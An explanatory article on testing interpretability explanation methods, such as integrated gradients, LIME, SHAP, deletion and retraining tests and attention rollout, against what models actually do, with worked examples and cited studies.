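# Testing interpretability methods against what the model does instead of human judgement

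## Explanation methods and the missing answer key

Interpretability research tries to find out why a trained machine-learning model produces its outputs. Its basic tool is the explanation method, a procedure that takes a model, usually with one input, and produces an account of what the output depended on. This may be a heat map laid over a photograph, a few highlighted words, a paragraph of prose or a list of internal components. Different methods often give different results for the same prediction, and people cannot tell which result describes the model correctly just by looking at them. A growing body of work therefore tests explanations against the model itself instead of human judgement.

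The difference can matter in law. In the United States, a lender that refuses someone credit must state the principal reasons, and when a machine-learning model made the decision, an explanation method may supply them. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) interpret the regulation and its purpose as requiring the actual reasons for the model's decision, so that a list of sensible reasons that played no part in the refusal would not comply.

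### Networks, activations and attention

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations. It receives an image or text as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored values called weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple non-linear function, commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The intermediate numbers the network computes between input and output are called activations. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps until the outputs on example data are close to the desired ones. After that, the weights stay fixed, while the activations still vary with the input.

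The transformer is the kind of network behind today's language models. It cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of activations for each token, which every layer updates. Information passes between tokens through attention. For each token, a component called an attention head computes attention weights, one for every token it can draw on. These weights are between zero and one and add up to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of information from those tokens, then adds the result to the token's own activations. Despite their name, attention weights are activations, because the network computes them afresh for every input.

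*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists attention weights among the established ways of scoring tokens. If a head gives "dog" a weight of 0.8 when updating "it", most of that head's average came from the position of "dog". The weight may not show how much the word "dog" affected the output, because by the middle of a network that position also holds information from its neighbours, and later layers may not use what the head delivered.

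### Five attribution methods

Most commonly used explanation methods produce an attribution, which gives each input part or model component a number for its contribution to the output. In this section, f(x) is the score that a model assigns to its answer on input x, such as the probability of "dog", and xᵢ is one part of the input, such as a pixel or a word.

The oldest of the five methods uses the gradient. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a coefficient and adds up the results. The size of a coefficient shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image it behaves roughly like a linear model whose coefficients are the derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. Computing a map of their absolute values takes a single backward pass through the network.

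A derivative describes only very small changes, though. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the derivative is zero, so the gradient method gives no credit to the only input there is. Their alternative, integrated gradients, starts from a reference input x′, for instance a black image, and follows the straight line from there to x:

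attributionᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

This is the distance travelled times the average derivative along the path. In the example, starting from 0, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average is ½ and the distance is 2, so the input receives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

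Occlusion needs no calculus. It is a form of ablation, the removal or replacement of an input part or internal signal to see how the output changes:

attributionᵢ = f(x) − f(x with part i replaced)

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) slid a grey square across photographs and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply when the square hid the dog's face, and the top answer became "tennis ball".

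LIME removes many parts at once. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe it, the method makes thousands of copies of a text with random words missing, runs the model on each copy, and fits a small linear model g to the scores. It does so by minimising

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

over the copies z, where π(z) gives more influence to copies that resemble the original. A cap on the number of words keeps the result readable. The coefficients of g are the explanation, and they describe the model only in the neighbourhood of this one text.

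SHAP borrows from game theory a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the M features of an input as the players. Add the features one at a time in some order, note how far the output moves when feature i arrives, and average over all possible orders:

attributionᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

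Here S runs over the sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee showed that, within a broad class of additive methods, this is the only rule that meets three conditions. The attributions, plus a constant for the empty input, must sum to the output. A missing feature must get zero. If a change to the model raises a feature's contribution, that feature's attribution must not fall. The number of terms in the exact sum doubles with each added feature, so in practice programs estimate the sum from samples.

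Apart from the plain gradient, all of these methods need a value to replace what they remove, such as black, grey, an average or a blank. The choice of value can determine how much credit each feature gets. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) works through the model f = x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With replacement values of (0, 0), integrated gradients credits each feature with ½. With (1, 0), it gives x₁ nothing and x₂ everything. Both calculations are correct, but the first divides up the increase from f(0, 0) and the second divides up the increase from f(1, 0).

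Methods can also disagree when they use the same replacement values. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with zeros as replacements. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. The game-theoretic rule splits the credit evenly, because the minimum stays at zero until both features have their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective". Methods disagree beyond toy functions too. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

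### Why nobody can mark the explanations

Disagreement of this sort is easy to settle for an image classifier. Its developers hold back some labelled photographs, run the classifier on them and count the errors. Explanations have no such labels. *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, a chapter of an online textbook, says that real-world data contain no ground truth for explanations and that only simulated data can supply something like one.

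An engineer with access to a network can print out every weight and activation, but the printout lacks a short account of what those billions of numbers amount to, which is what an explanation method is supposed to provide. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) concludes that people cannot judge whether an explanation is correct, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For the same reason, nobody can write the correct explanations in advance for a method to learn from.

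When an attribution looks odd, the method may be at fault, the model may really behave oddly, or the test may have altered the input so much that the model's response means little. Sundararajan and colleagues found no experiment that could tell these cases apart, so they turned to axioms, conditions that any reasonable attribution should meet. Axioms rule out some methods, but the product x₁ × x₂ shows how much they leave undecided.

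Evaluators can also easily choose the wrong answer key. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) separate the features that determine the label in the world from the features that influence the model's prediction. These can be very different, as they were for a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of unseen posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction picked out the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism class. This explanation would fail against a key made of religious vocabulary, but it probably described the classifier correctly, and it was useful because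 it exposed a bad model.

### Fidelity and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg give the two standards their usual definitions. Fidelity, which they and many others call faithfulness, is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. An explanation can have either one without the other.

Dermatologists often mark a suspicious mole with violet ink before they remove it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) reports a test of a melanoma-recognition network approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed 130 lesions, 107 of them harmless, with and without ink. The network correctly classified 84.1 per cent of the harmless lesions as harmless when they were unmarked. The figure fell to 45.8 per cent when there was ink beside the same lesions,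 and rose to 97.2 per cent when the researchers cropped the ink out. They suspected that ink had been common in the melanoma photographs used for training.

If this network called a harmless, inked mole a melanoma, one heat map might be brightest on the ink and another on the mole's irregular border, where a dermatologist would look. The study did not ask anyone to choose between such maps, but people would probably choose the border map because it agrees with medical training, while the ink map looks like a fault in the explanation method. Yet if the ink tipped the decision, the ink map is the correct one, and a doctor who trusted the border map would go on trusting the network. The study's gradient heat maps did associate the false alarms with the markings, but the comparison of photographs is stronger evidence because the lesions were the same and the ink was the deliberate change.

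Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement of explanations should not be used to test their fidelity. This includes indirect judgement, such as comparing an explanation with words that annotators highlighted as relevant, because annotators mark what a model ought to use. They also warn against a pass-or-fail standard. Any explanation short enough to read leaves out part of the computation, so a determined critic will always find inputs on which it is wrong. It is more useful to ask how far and how often the explanation can be relied on.

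Researchers don't agree on terms. Jacovi and Goldberg use "fidelity" in a narrower sense, for the share of a model's decisions that a simpler stand-in model reproduces. Reproducing a model's outputs does little to guarantee that an explanation is accurate. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that explanations can reproduce the outputs equally well and still give conflicting accounts of how the model produced them.

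### Three levels of testing, and the stand-ins

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) divided evaluation methods into three kinds, a division that much of the field still uses. Application-grounded evaluation gives the explanation to experts doing their real work, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measures whether the work improves. Human-grounded evaluation gives lay people a simplified task, such as picking the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from the input and the explanation. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and computes a formal proxy for quality, such as the depth of a decision tree. It is the cheapest of the three, and Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend it mainly where earlier experiments with people have shown that the proxy is good.

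Experiments with people are useful, but success in them does not show that an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would soon make better decisions because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, even though none of the highlights would accurately show what the model used.

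Doshi-Velez and Kim's own examples of formal proxies, such as a shallow tree or a short list of features, do not measure fidelity either. They are easy for a person to follow whether or not they match the model. To test the match, researchers need a proxy ground truth against which they can score explanations. This is a measurable stand-in for the ground-truth flow, the route information takes from input to output inside the model, whether or not anyone can observe it. DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, makes a similar distinction among datasets that come with reference explanations. References that follow from how the data was constructed can test fidelity, while those from human annotators test plausibility.

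Researchers have built such stand-ins in several ways. They delete the input parts that an explanation ranks highest and see how the prediction changes. They plant a cue in the training data so they know what the model should be using. They build a network around a known circuit, a subset of components and connections that carries out a specific behaviour, or identify a circuit in an existing network through long study. They train language models to hide a behaviour and see whether a tool can find it. They also check whether a second model can rebuild a network's activations from the explanation alone. Each approach has many variants. According to Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues counted more than 400 metrics for explanations of all kinds in *Unifying VXAI* (2025). Shanklin and colleagues proved that three widely used measures of fidelity can rank the same two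 explanations in opposite orders.

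## Deletion tests on ordinary models

Deletion tests remove the input parts that an explanation ranks highest, then rerun the model. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) describes the principle behind these tests, which is that changing an important feature should have a large effect on the prediction. Anyone who can run a model can test it this way, without a special dataset or knowledge of its internals, but the result depends heavily on what counts as removing an input part.

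### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven language datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. Overlap with those passages measures plausibility. For fidelity, DeYoung and colleagues proposed two scores that use only the model's own predictions:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted words)

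sufficiency = f(x) − f(the highlighted words alone)

Here f is the probability the model gives to its original answer. A good explanation has a high comprehensiveness score, because removing the highlighted words lowers f a lot, and a low sufficiency score, because keeping only those words barely lowers f.

Both scores change with the number of words highlighted, so evaluators usually average over several amounts. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, average sufficiency over explanations that keep 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the tokens. Zhou and Shah go through the whole ranking one word at a time. For a text of L words, they compute

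comprehensiveness = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(x without the top l words) ]

sufficiency = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [ f(x) − f(the top l words alone) ]

where l runs from 0 to L.

Suppose a sentiment classifier gives "truly great film" a 0.95 probability of being positive. Two explanations rank the words in opposite orders, and the evaluator deletes words following each ranking.

| Words removed | Order: great, truly, film | Order: film, truly, great |
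|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first order has a comprehensiveness of (0 + 0.40 + 0.45 + 0.45)/4 = 0.325. The second has (0 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.45)/4 = 0.1275. The explanation that put "great" first scores higher because the probability fell early.

The same table gives the sufficiency scores, because keeping only "great" is the same as removing "film" and "truly". The order that starts with "great" scores (0.45 + 0.05 + 0.01 + 0)/4 = 0.1275, and the reverse order scores 0.325. Under these formulas, the sufficiency of a ranking always equals the comprehensiveness of the reversed ranking.

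Even a worthless ranking has a comprehensiveness above zero because the evaluator eventually deletes everything, so scores should be compared with those of a random ranking. Zhou and Shah tested a sentiment classifier on film-review sentences averaging 19 words. Random rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.218 and a sufficiency of 0.212. The plain gradient scored 0.327 and 0.108, and LIME scored 0.682 and 0.033. By this test, LIME's rankings were much better than chance and the gradient's were modestly better.

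These two scores depend only on how an explanation ranks the words by importance. Two explanations that rank the words in the same order get the same scores, even if one credits "great" with nearly all of the prediction and the other puts it barely ahead of "truly".

### Deletion and insertion curves

Researchers who work with images usually plot the model's output as they replace more and more pixels. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, define the two standard scores for an image with d features as

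deletion = Σ f(x with the top i features replaced)

insertion = Σ f(x with everything except the top i features replaced)

where i runs from 1 to d. Each sum is the area under a curve. Deletion should be low, because the output should fall quickly, and insertion should be high, because the output should recover quickly when the evaluator restores the top-ranked pixels first. Comprehensiveness is the deletion curve turned upside down. In the film example, the better order has an average height of 0.625, and 0.95 − 0.625 = 0.325.

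Many papers, including *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026), now measure fidelity as the insertion score minus the deletion score. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (Akter et al., 2026) describes a version of the deletion test that removes whole regions instead of single pixels. *Learn to Rank* (2026) also tracks the classifier's accuracy over a whole set of images, removing the highest-ranked regions in one run and the lowest-ranked in another.

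All these scores need only the model and the explanation, so a program can search directly for the ranking that maximises them, as Zhou and Shah do. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) also describes a wrapper that inflates comprehensiveness and sufficiency.

### When one word can stand in for another

The simplest deletion test removes only the top-ranked word and checks whether the model changes its answer. Zhou and Shah point out that this test fails on a sentence such as "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." If the classifier needs only one of the three adjectives, deleting any one of them leaves the output unchanged. Occlusion would give all three a score of zero, although together they determine the answer.

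*Double Trouble* (2021) reports that a sentiment model classified "Enormously entertaining for moviegoers of any age." as positive with a confidence of 1.0 whichever single word was deleted, including "entertaining".

Removing words cumulatively helps because the output falls once the last adjective is removed, so an explanation that ranks all three adjectives at the top scores better than one that scatters them through the list. The test still cannot measure how much the model relies on each adjective. If the output stays at 0.95 until the third adjective is removed, all six orders of the three adjectives produce the same curve.

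### The off-distribution objection

Deleting "great" from the example leaves "truly film", a phrase no one would write. Painting half of a photograph's pixels grey also produces an unnatural input. Such inputs are off-distribution, meaning unlike the training data, so a model's output may change because the input is strange rather than because the evidence the model relied on is missing.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this effect can be. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, correctly classified 76.68 per cent of intact test images from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels with a constant value, its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent. New networks of the same design, trained on images damaged in the same way, reached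 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed to recognise the objects had survived, but the original network could not use it in that form.

A steep deletion curve is therefore weak evidence that an explanation identifies the pixels the model uses. Hooker and colleagues found that several attribution methods seemed to work under the ordinary deletion test, but so did choosing pixels at random.

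The three main replies to the objection are to look for a better replacement value, to retrain the model on the altered inputs, and to use a model whose training included inputs with missing parts.

### Changing the replacement value

Picard and colleagues tested how much the replacement value affects deletion scores. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using over 2,000 images, and repeated the test with different replacements, including zero, the mean, the median, added noise, local averages, shuffled pixels, and versions of the image that kept only part of its frequency content. The ranking of the methods changed substantially with the replacement, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable one. Deletion was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a different kind of image network.

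Even in a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b, which feature matters more can depend on how the evaluator changes the features. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3 and the inputs are 6 and 1. Replacing a feature with zero removes wᵢxᵢ from the output, which is 6 for the first feature and 3 for the second, so the first matters more under this test. Adding uniform random noise between 0 and 1 to a feature changes the output by wᵢ/2 on average, which is 0.5 for the first feature and 1.5 for the second, so the second matters more.

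Picard and colleagues prove that when deletion sets features to zero, the best score goes to methods that rank features by wᵢxᵢ, such as occlusion and integrated gradients. They also state that using noise instead favours the plain gradient, which ranks by wᵢ, but their proof of this has a sign error. Lower deletion scores are better, and positive noise on a positively weighted feature raises the output, so the best order is the reverse of the gradient's. Their main conclusion still holds, because the best order depends on wᵢxᵢ with zeros and on wᵢ alone with noise.

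Insertion gave a much steadier ranking on the ResNet-50, but for the bad reason that it favoured methods that brought the image close to the training data in the fewest steps. An insertion test starts from an image made entirely of replacement values. Picard and colleagues used the network's activations to measure how far each altered image was from the nearest training image, and found that about 80 per cent of the insertion score came from images far outside the training data. Most of the deletion score came from more ordinary images.

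Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting one score from the other as a more stable measure, but Picard and colleagues found that the resulting ranking of 12 methods still changed across 10 replacements. Current papers often use several replacements. *Learn to Rank* averages its scores over black, mean-coloured and blurred images, and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* uses two kinds of perturbation. Averaging makes the score less dependent on any one replacement, but it still depends on which replacements the researchers include.

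Another approach is to fill the gap with something realistic. *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) averages a classifier's predictions over the likely words a language model predicts for the gap. The paper reports that replacing tokens with zeros often gave high attributions to punctuation and to the word "to", and that its own method did this less. But a realistic filling can restore the evidence that the evaluator meant to remove. For example, a likely word for the gap in "truly ___ film" is "wonderful". Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. If an image generator fills in the missing background, it will probably add more snow, and the deletion test will wrongly suggest that the background did not matter.

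Their own remedy is a separate replacement image for each model, because the networks they tested confidently assigned classes to most of the blank-looking images they tried, such as a grey square. An optimiser searches for an image that brings the activations entering the network's last layer to zero. It keeps the strength of each frequency at the dataset average and adjusts only the phases, so the result stays closer to natural images. This replacement removed more information than the usual ones for a given departure from the training data.

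The improvement is limited. The optimiser may not find the best image, and the search must be repeated for each new model. Pasting parts of the resulting image into a photograph still produces an unnatural picture. A better balance between two measured quantities also does not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct.

The test and the explanation can also use different replacements for removed input. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, warn that this mismatch can bias the comparison. For example, if integrated gradients starts from a black image but the test paints pixels with the average colour, the two measure the effects of different changes. Sarpong and Commey propose that every attribution study should report what it takes "absence" to mean. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case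 study on breast MRI scans, adds two more choices to report, the size of the removed patches and whether the evaluator tracks the predicted class or the true one.

### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"). An evaluator computes an attribution map for every training and test image, replaces the top-ranked share of pixels in each image with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network is trained on images with these gaps, the gaps themselves should not lower its accuracy. If it does badly on the altered test images, the removed pixels must have been useful.

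They applied the test to three large image datasets, with 10 to 90 per cent of the pixels removed, and trained five networks for each setting. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and a related method called guided backpropagation did no better than random rankings, and usually did worse. They also did no better than a simple edge detector that ignores the network. Two methods that compute many maps from noisy copies of the image did far better than random. One averages the squares of the maps, and the other takes their variance.

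ROAR tests a different network from the one the attribution maps explain, so the basic methods' poor results don't show that their maps are unfaithful. Suppose a photograph contains two equally good clues and the original network uses only one. A correct explanation highlights that clue, the evaluator removes it, and the new network learns to use the other. Accuracy stays high, so the correct explanation gets a bad score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of model and the possibility of redundant clues, and recommend removing different shares of the input to see where accuracy drops.

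Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difficulty. They built examples with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it stayed level until those 12 were gone, and they took this as proof that retraining gives the right answer. But all 16 features share a large noise term, and the best linear fit gives weight to the "uninformative" features because they help to cancel it, so the original model did use them. Retraining correctly showed which features carry information about the label, while deletion without retraining was closer to showing what this model relied on.

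*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained network can also use the positions of the missing pixels as clues to the correct label. If an explanation method outlines the bird in every bird photograph, removing the bird leaves a bird-shaped hole, and the network can learn to label the photograph from the shape of the hole.

Cai and colleagues found another leak, which they call the sign issue. Suppose a classifier must tell tigers from zebras, and stripes are stronger evidence for a zebra. Stripes have a positive attribution in zebra photographs, so ROAR removes them. In tiger photographs they have a negative attribution, because they count against "tiger", so ROAR leaves them in. Only the tigers then have stripes, and the new network can identify them from stripes alone. Cai and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, removal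 makes such shared features more informative.

The evaluators tried several repairs. One ranks features by the size of their attribution and ignores the sign, though redundant clues can still mislead it. Another keeps the top-ranked pixels, removes the rest and retrains, so a good explanation should now preserve accuracy. The version that takes the least compute also keeps the top-ranked pixels, but retrains only the last layer of the original network, on a tenth of the data. It runs about 100 times faster than full retraining and leaves most of the explained network unchanged. On three small image datasets, integrated gradients scored better than the plain gradient and a smoothed version of it whenever they kept the top-ranked pixels.

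Cai and colleagues treat this as support for their tests because theory had led them to expect integrated gradients to win. That reasoning is partly circular, since a fidelity test is meant to find out whether a well-motivated method works. But in their larger experiment, on a transformer called Swin-T trained on ImageNet, integrated gradients did about as badly as random rankings. This time they blamed the method, suggesting that its straight path can miss features whose effects cancel, as in f = (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a starting point of (0, 0), where it gives both inputs zero. This explanation is plausible, but they had blamed the test for similar results under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and found that this barely distinguished between methods.

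Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a problem with ROAR that does not depend on which method one thinks should win. They blurred finished attribution maps before running ROAR. The blur has no access to the network, so it cannot add information about what the network does. Yet it improved the average ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, and the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons under ROAD, a later variant designed to keep the altered images closer to ordinary ones. Many of the individual differences were small.

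The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. On a dataset of bird photographs, Song and colleagues removed half of each image at random and retrained the network. Accuracy was 70.99 per cent when they removed scattered pixels and 28.15 per cent when they removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neighbouring pixels carry similar information, so a network can compensate for scattered gaps but cannot recover a whole missing region. Neither choice of pixels depended on the network, but the rectangle would score as a far better explanation in a deletion test.

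This casts doubt on the two methods that did best in the original ROAR study. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. The two methods may have scored well because they found the right regions or because they left holes of a more damaging shape, and the ROAR scores can't be used to determine which.

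### Models trained on masked inputs

The off-distribution objection is much weaker if a model has always worked with missing parts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this in its definition of fidelity, which sets two conditions on an attribution for a stated set of changes to the model or its input. The attribution's numbers must predict the effects of those changes within a stated tolerance (agreement), and the changes must be of a kind that the training supported (validity). A deletion test that replaces words with zeros on a model that never saw such zeros fails the validity condition, however well the numbers fit.

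Their company, Guide Labs, trained a language model called Steerling-8B to meet the definition. Training replaces a random share of the tokens, anywhere from none to all, with a special mask, and the model learns to reconstruct the originals. A token's attribution is how much the output score falls when the mask replaces it. The model has seen the mask in training and learned to treat it as meaning roughly "no information here".

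This solves the replacement problem better than a grey square does, but other problems remain. Masking one of three synonyms will still have little effect. A model that has learned to reconstruct hidden words can also partly infer the missing word from its neighbours, so the attribution measures what the word adds to its context. And if an attribution is defined as the effect of masking one token, it agrees with that effect by definition. The agreement condition is therefore a real test only when attributions must predict something else, such as the effect of masking several tokens together.

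The approach also does little for a model already trained in the ordinary way. A developer can fine-tune such a model on masked inputs, as in earlier work that Madsen and colleagues cite, but the evaluator then explains the fine-tuned model rather than the original. Training on masked inputs from the start avoids this problem, with some loss of performance. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark results of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs designed both the definition and the model that meets it, so an outside test would be useful.

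### How much each explanation leaves in

Comparisons between attribution methods can also go wrong because the test removes different amounts of text for each method. This happens with soft deletion, which Zhao and Shan introduced for language models in 2024 to avoid the sharp damage done by cutting words out. Soft deletion scales the attribution scores to between zero and one and uses them as probabilities. In the sufficiency test, a token with a score of 0.8 has an 80 per cent chance of staying. Otherwise the test sets the token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. The comprehensiveness test reverses these chances.

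The evaluator then compares the model's probabilities for the next token before and after. Let D be the distance between the two sets of probabilities, and D₀ the distance when every input embedding is zero. The scores are

soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D / D₀

where each D comes from its own version of the damaged text. Unlike the ordinary sufficiency score, soft sufficiency is better when it is higher.

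Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that a method that generally gives words higher scores keeps more of them, and so preserves the prediction better even if it hasn't found the important ones. They measured this on IMDb film reviews with Meta's open language model Llama. Grad-ELLM is their own attribution method, and value zeroing scores each token by the effect of setting its internal representation to zero.

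| Method | Original soft sufficiency | Average words kept |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Plain gradient | 0.087 | 21 |
| Attention weights | 0.052 | 17 |
| Value zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |

Random numbers came second, ahead of every established method, because they kept the most words.

The correction gives every method the same budget. Huang and Chan raise each attribution score sᵢ to a power α, chosen separately for each explanation so that

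(1/m) × Σ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of tokens and π is the share of the text that every method must keep on average. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 have an average of 0.37. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, with an average of 0.53. The order of the tokens does not change. The evaluator repeats the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reports the area under the resulting curve.

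With equal budgets, random scores fell to last place for soft sufficiency on the IMDb reviews, with both Llama and a second model, Mistral. Value zeroing rose from last place to the top two with both models. Grad-ELLM lost its lead on that measure, and no method was consistently best across the five datasets. The earlier ranking had mostly reflected how many words each method kept.

Soft comprehensiveness remained much less convincing after the correction. Grad-ELLM had the best average on both models, but Huang and Chan had chosen how many layers it uses by comparing these same scores across several settings. Random scores still beat some real methods on the IMDb reviews. On a set of single-sentence film reviews, they came first on one model and second on the other, so the test is a poor guide to which explanation methods to trust.

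Even on soft sufficiency, most methods clearly beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the text. Huang and Chan do not know whether the methods misrank the most important words or the model needs more context to do the task. They also acknowledge that a text with zeroed embeddings may still be unlike any the model would naturally receive. The correction therefore makes the comparison fairer but does not remove the objection that the test inputs are off-distribution.

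## Attention flow compared with ablation and gradients

Besides running deletion tests, researchers compare explanations with others they already trust. Abnar and Zuidema (2020) did this in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* for two methods, attention rollout and attention flow, which use a transformer's attention weights to estimate how much information from each input token reaches a later point in the network. Nobody can observe this flow of information directly, so they checked their estimates against an ablation test and gradients.

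### Why attention weights mislead in higher layers

Abnar and Zuidema trained a transformer with six layers of eight attention heads each to predict whether the next verb in a sentence is singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer is singular because the subject is "key", although "cabinets" is closer to the verb. The input includes an extra summary token, and the classifier uses only that token's final activations. The network was right 96 per cent of the time.

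In the lowest layers, the attention weights differed clearly between tokens. Above the third layer they were almost uniform, yet the network still distinguished subjects from other nouns. Information has mixed between positions by then, so a head can retrieve the information that the subject is singular from almost any position, even that of "cabinets".

Attention weights also leave out the residual connection, through which each layer adds its output to the activations already there. A token therefore keeps much of its own information even when the attention heads take nothing from its position. If V holds the activations of all the tokens and W the attention weights averaged over the heads, one layer computes roughly

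V_new = V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Each row of W + I adds up to two, so Abnar and Zuidema halve it:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Each row of A now estimates what share of a token's new activations came from each token in the layer below.

### Rollout and maximum flow

Attention rollout follows these shares down to the input. The share that travels along one path is the product of the shares at each step, and the total from one token to another is the sum over all the paths between them. Matrix multiplication does exactly this calculation:

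rollout = A_L × … × A₂ × A₁

Suppose a two-layer network receives the two-token input "red car". The rows and columns follow the token order, so the first row of W₁ means that "red" puts 0.6 of its attention on itself and 0.4 on "car".

W₁ = [[0.6, 0.4], [0.2, 0.8]], so A₁ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.1, 0.9]]

W₂ = [[0.5, 0.5], [0.9, 0.1]], so A₂ = [[0.75, 0.25], [0.45, 0.55]]

At the position of "red" in the top layer, rollout gives

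share from "red" = 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625

share from "car" = 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.375

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow from one token to another. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe. The two paths from the top of "red" down to the input "red" carry min(0.75, 0.8) + min(0.25, 0.1) = 0.85. The two paths down to the input "car" carry min(0.75, 0.2) + min(0.25, 0.9) = 0.45. These values add up to more than one because each is a separate calculation. In deeper networks, different paths share pipes, so a program has to run a maximum-flow algorithm instead of adding up the paths.

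| Method | Top of "red": from "red" / "car" | Top of "car": from "red" / "car" |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.9 / 0.1 |
| Rollout | 0.625 / 0.375 | 0.415 / 0.585 |
| Attention flow | 0.85 / 0.45 | 0.55 / 0.75 |

Raw attention suggests that nearly all the information at the "car" position in the top layer came from "red". Rollout and attention flow both rank "car" first because they account for the residual connection, which preserves the information already at that position.

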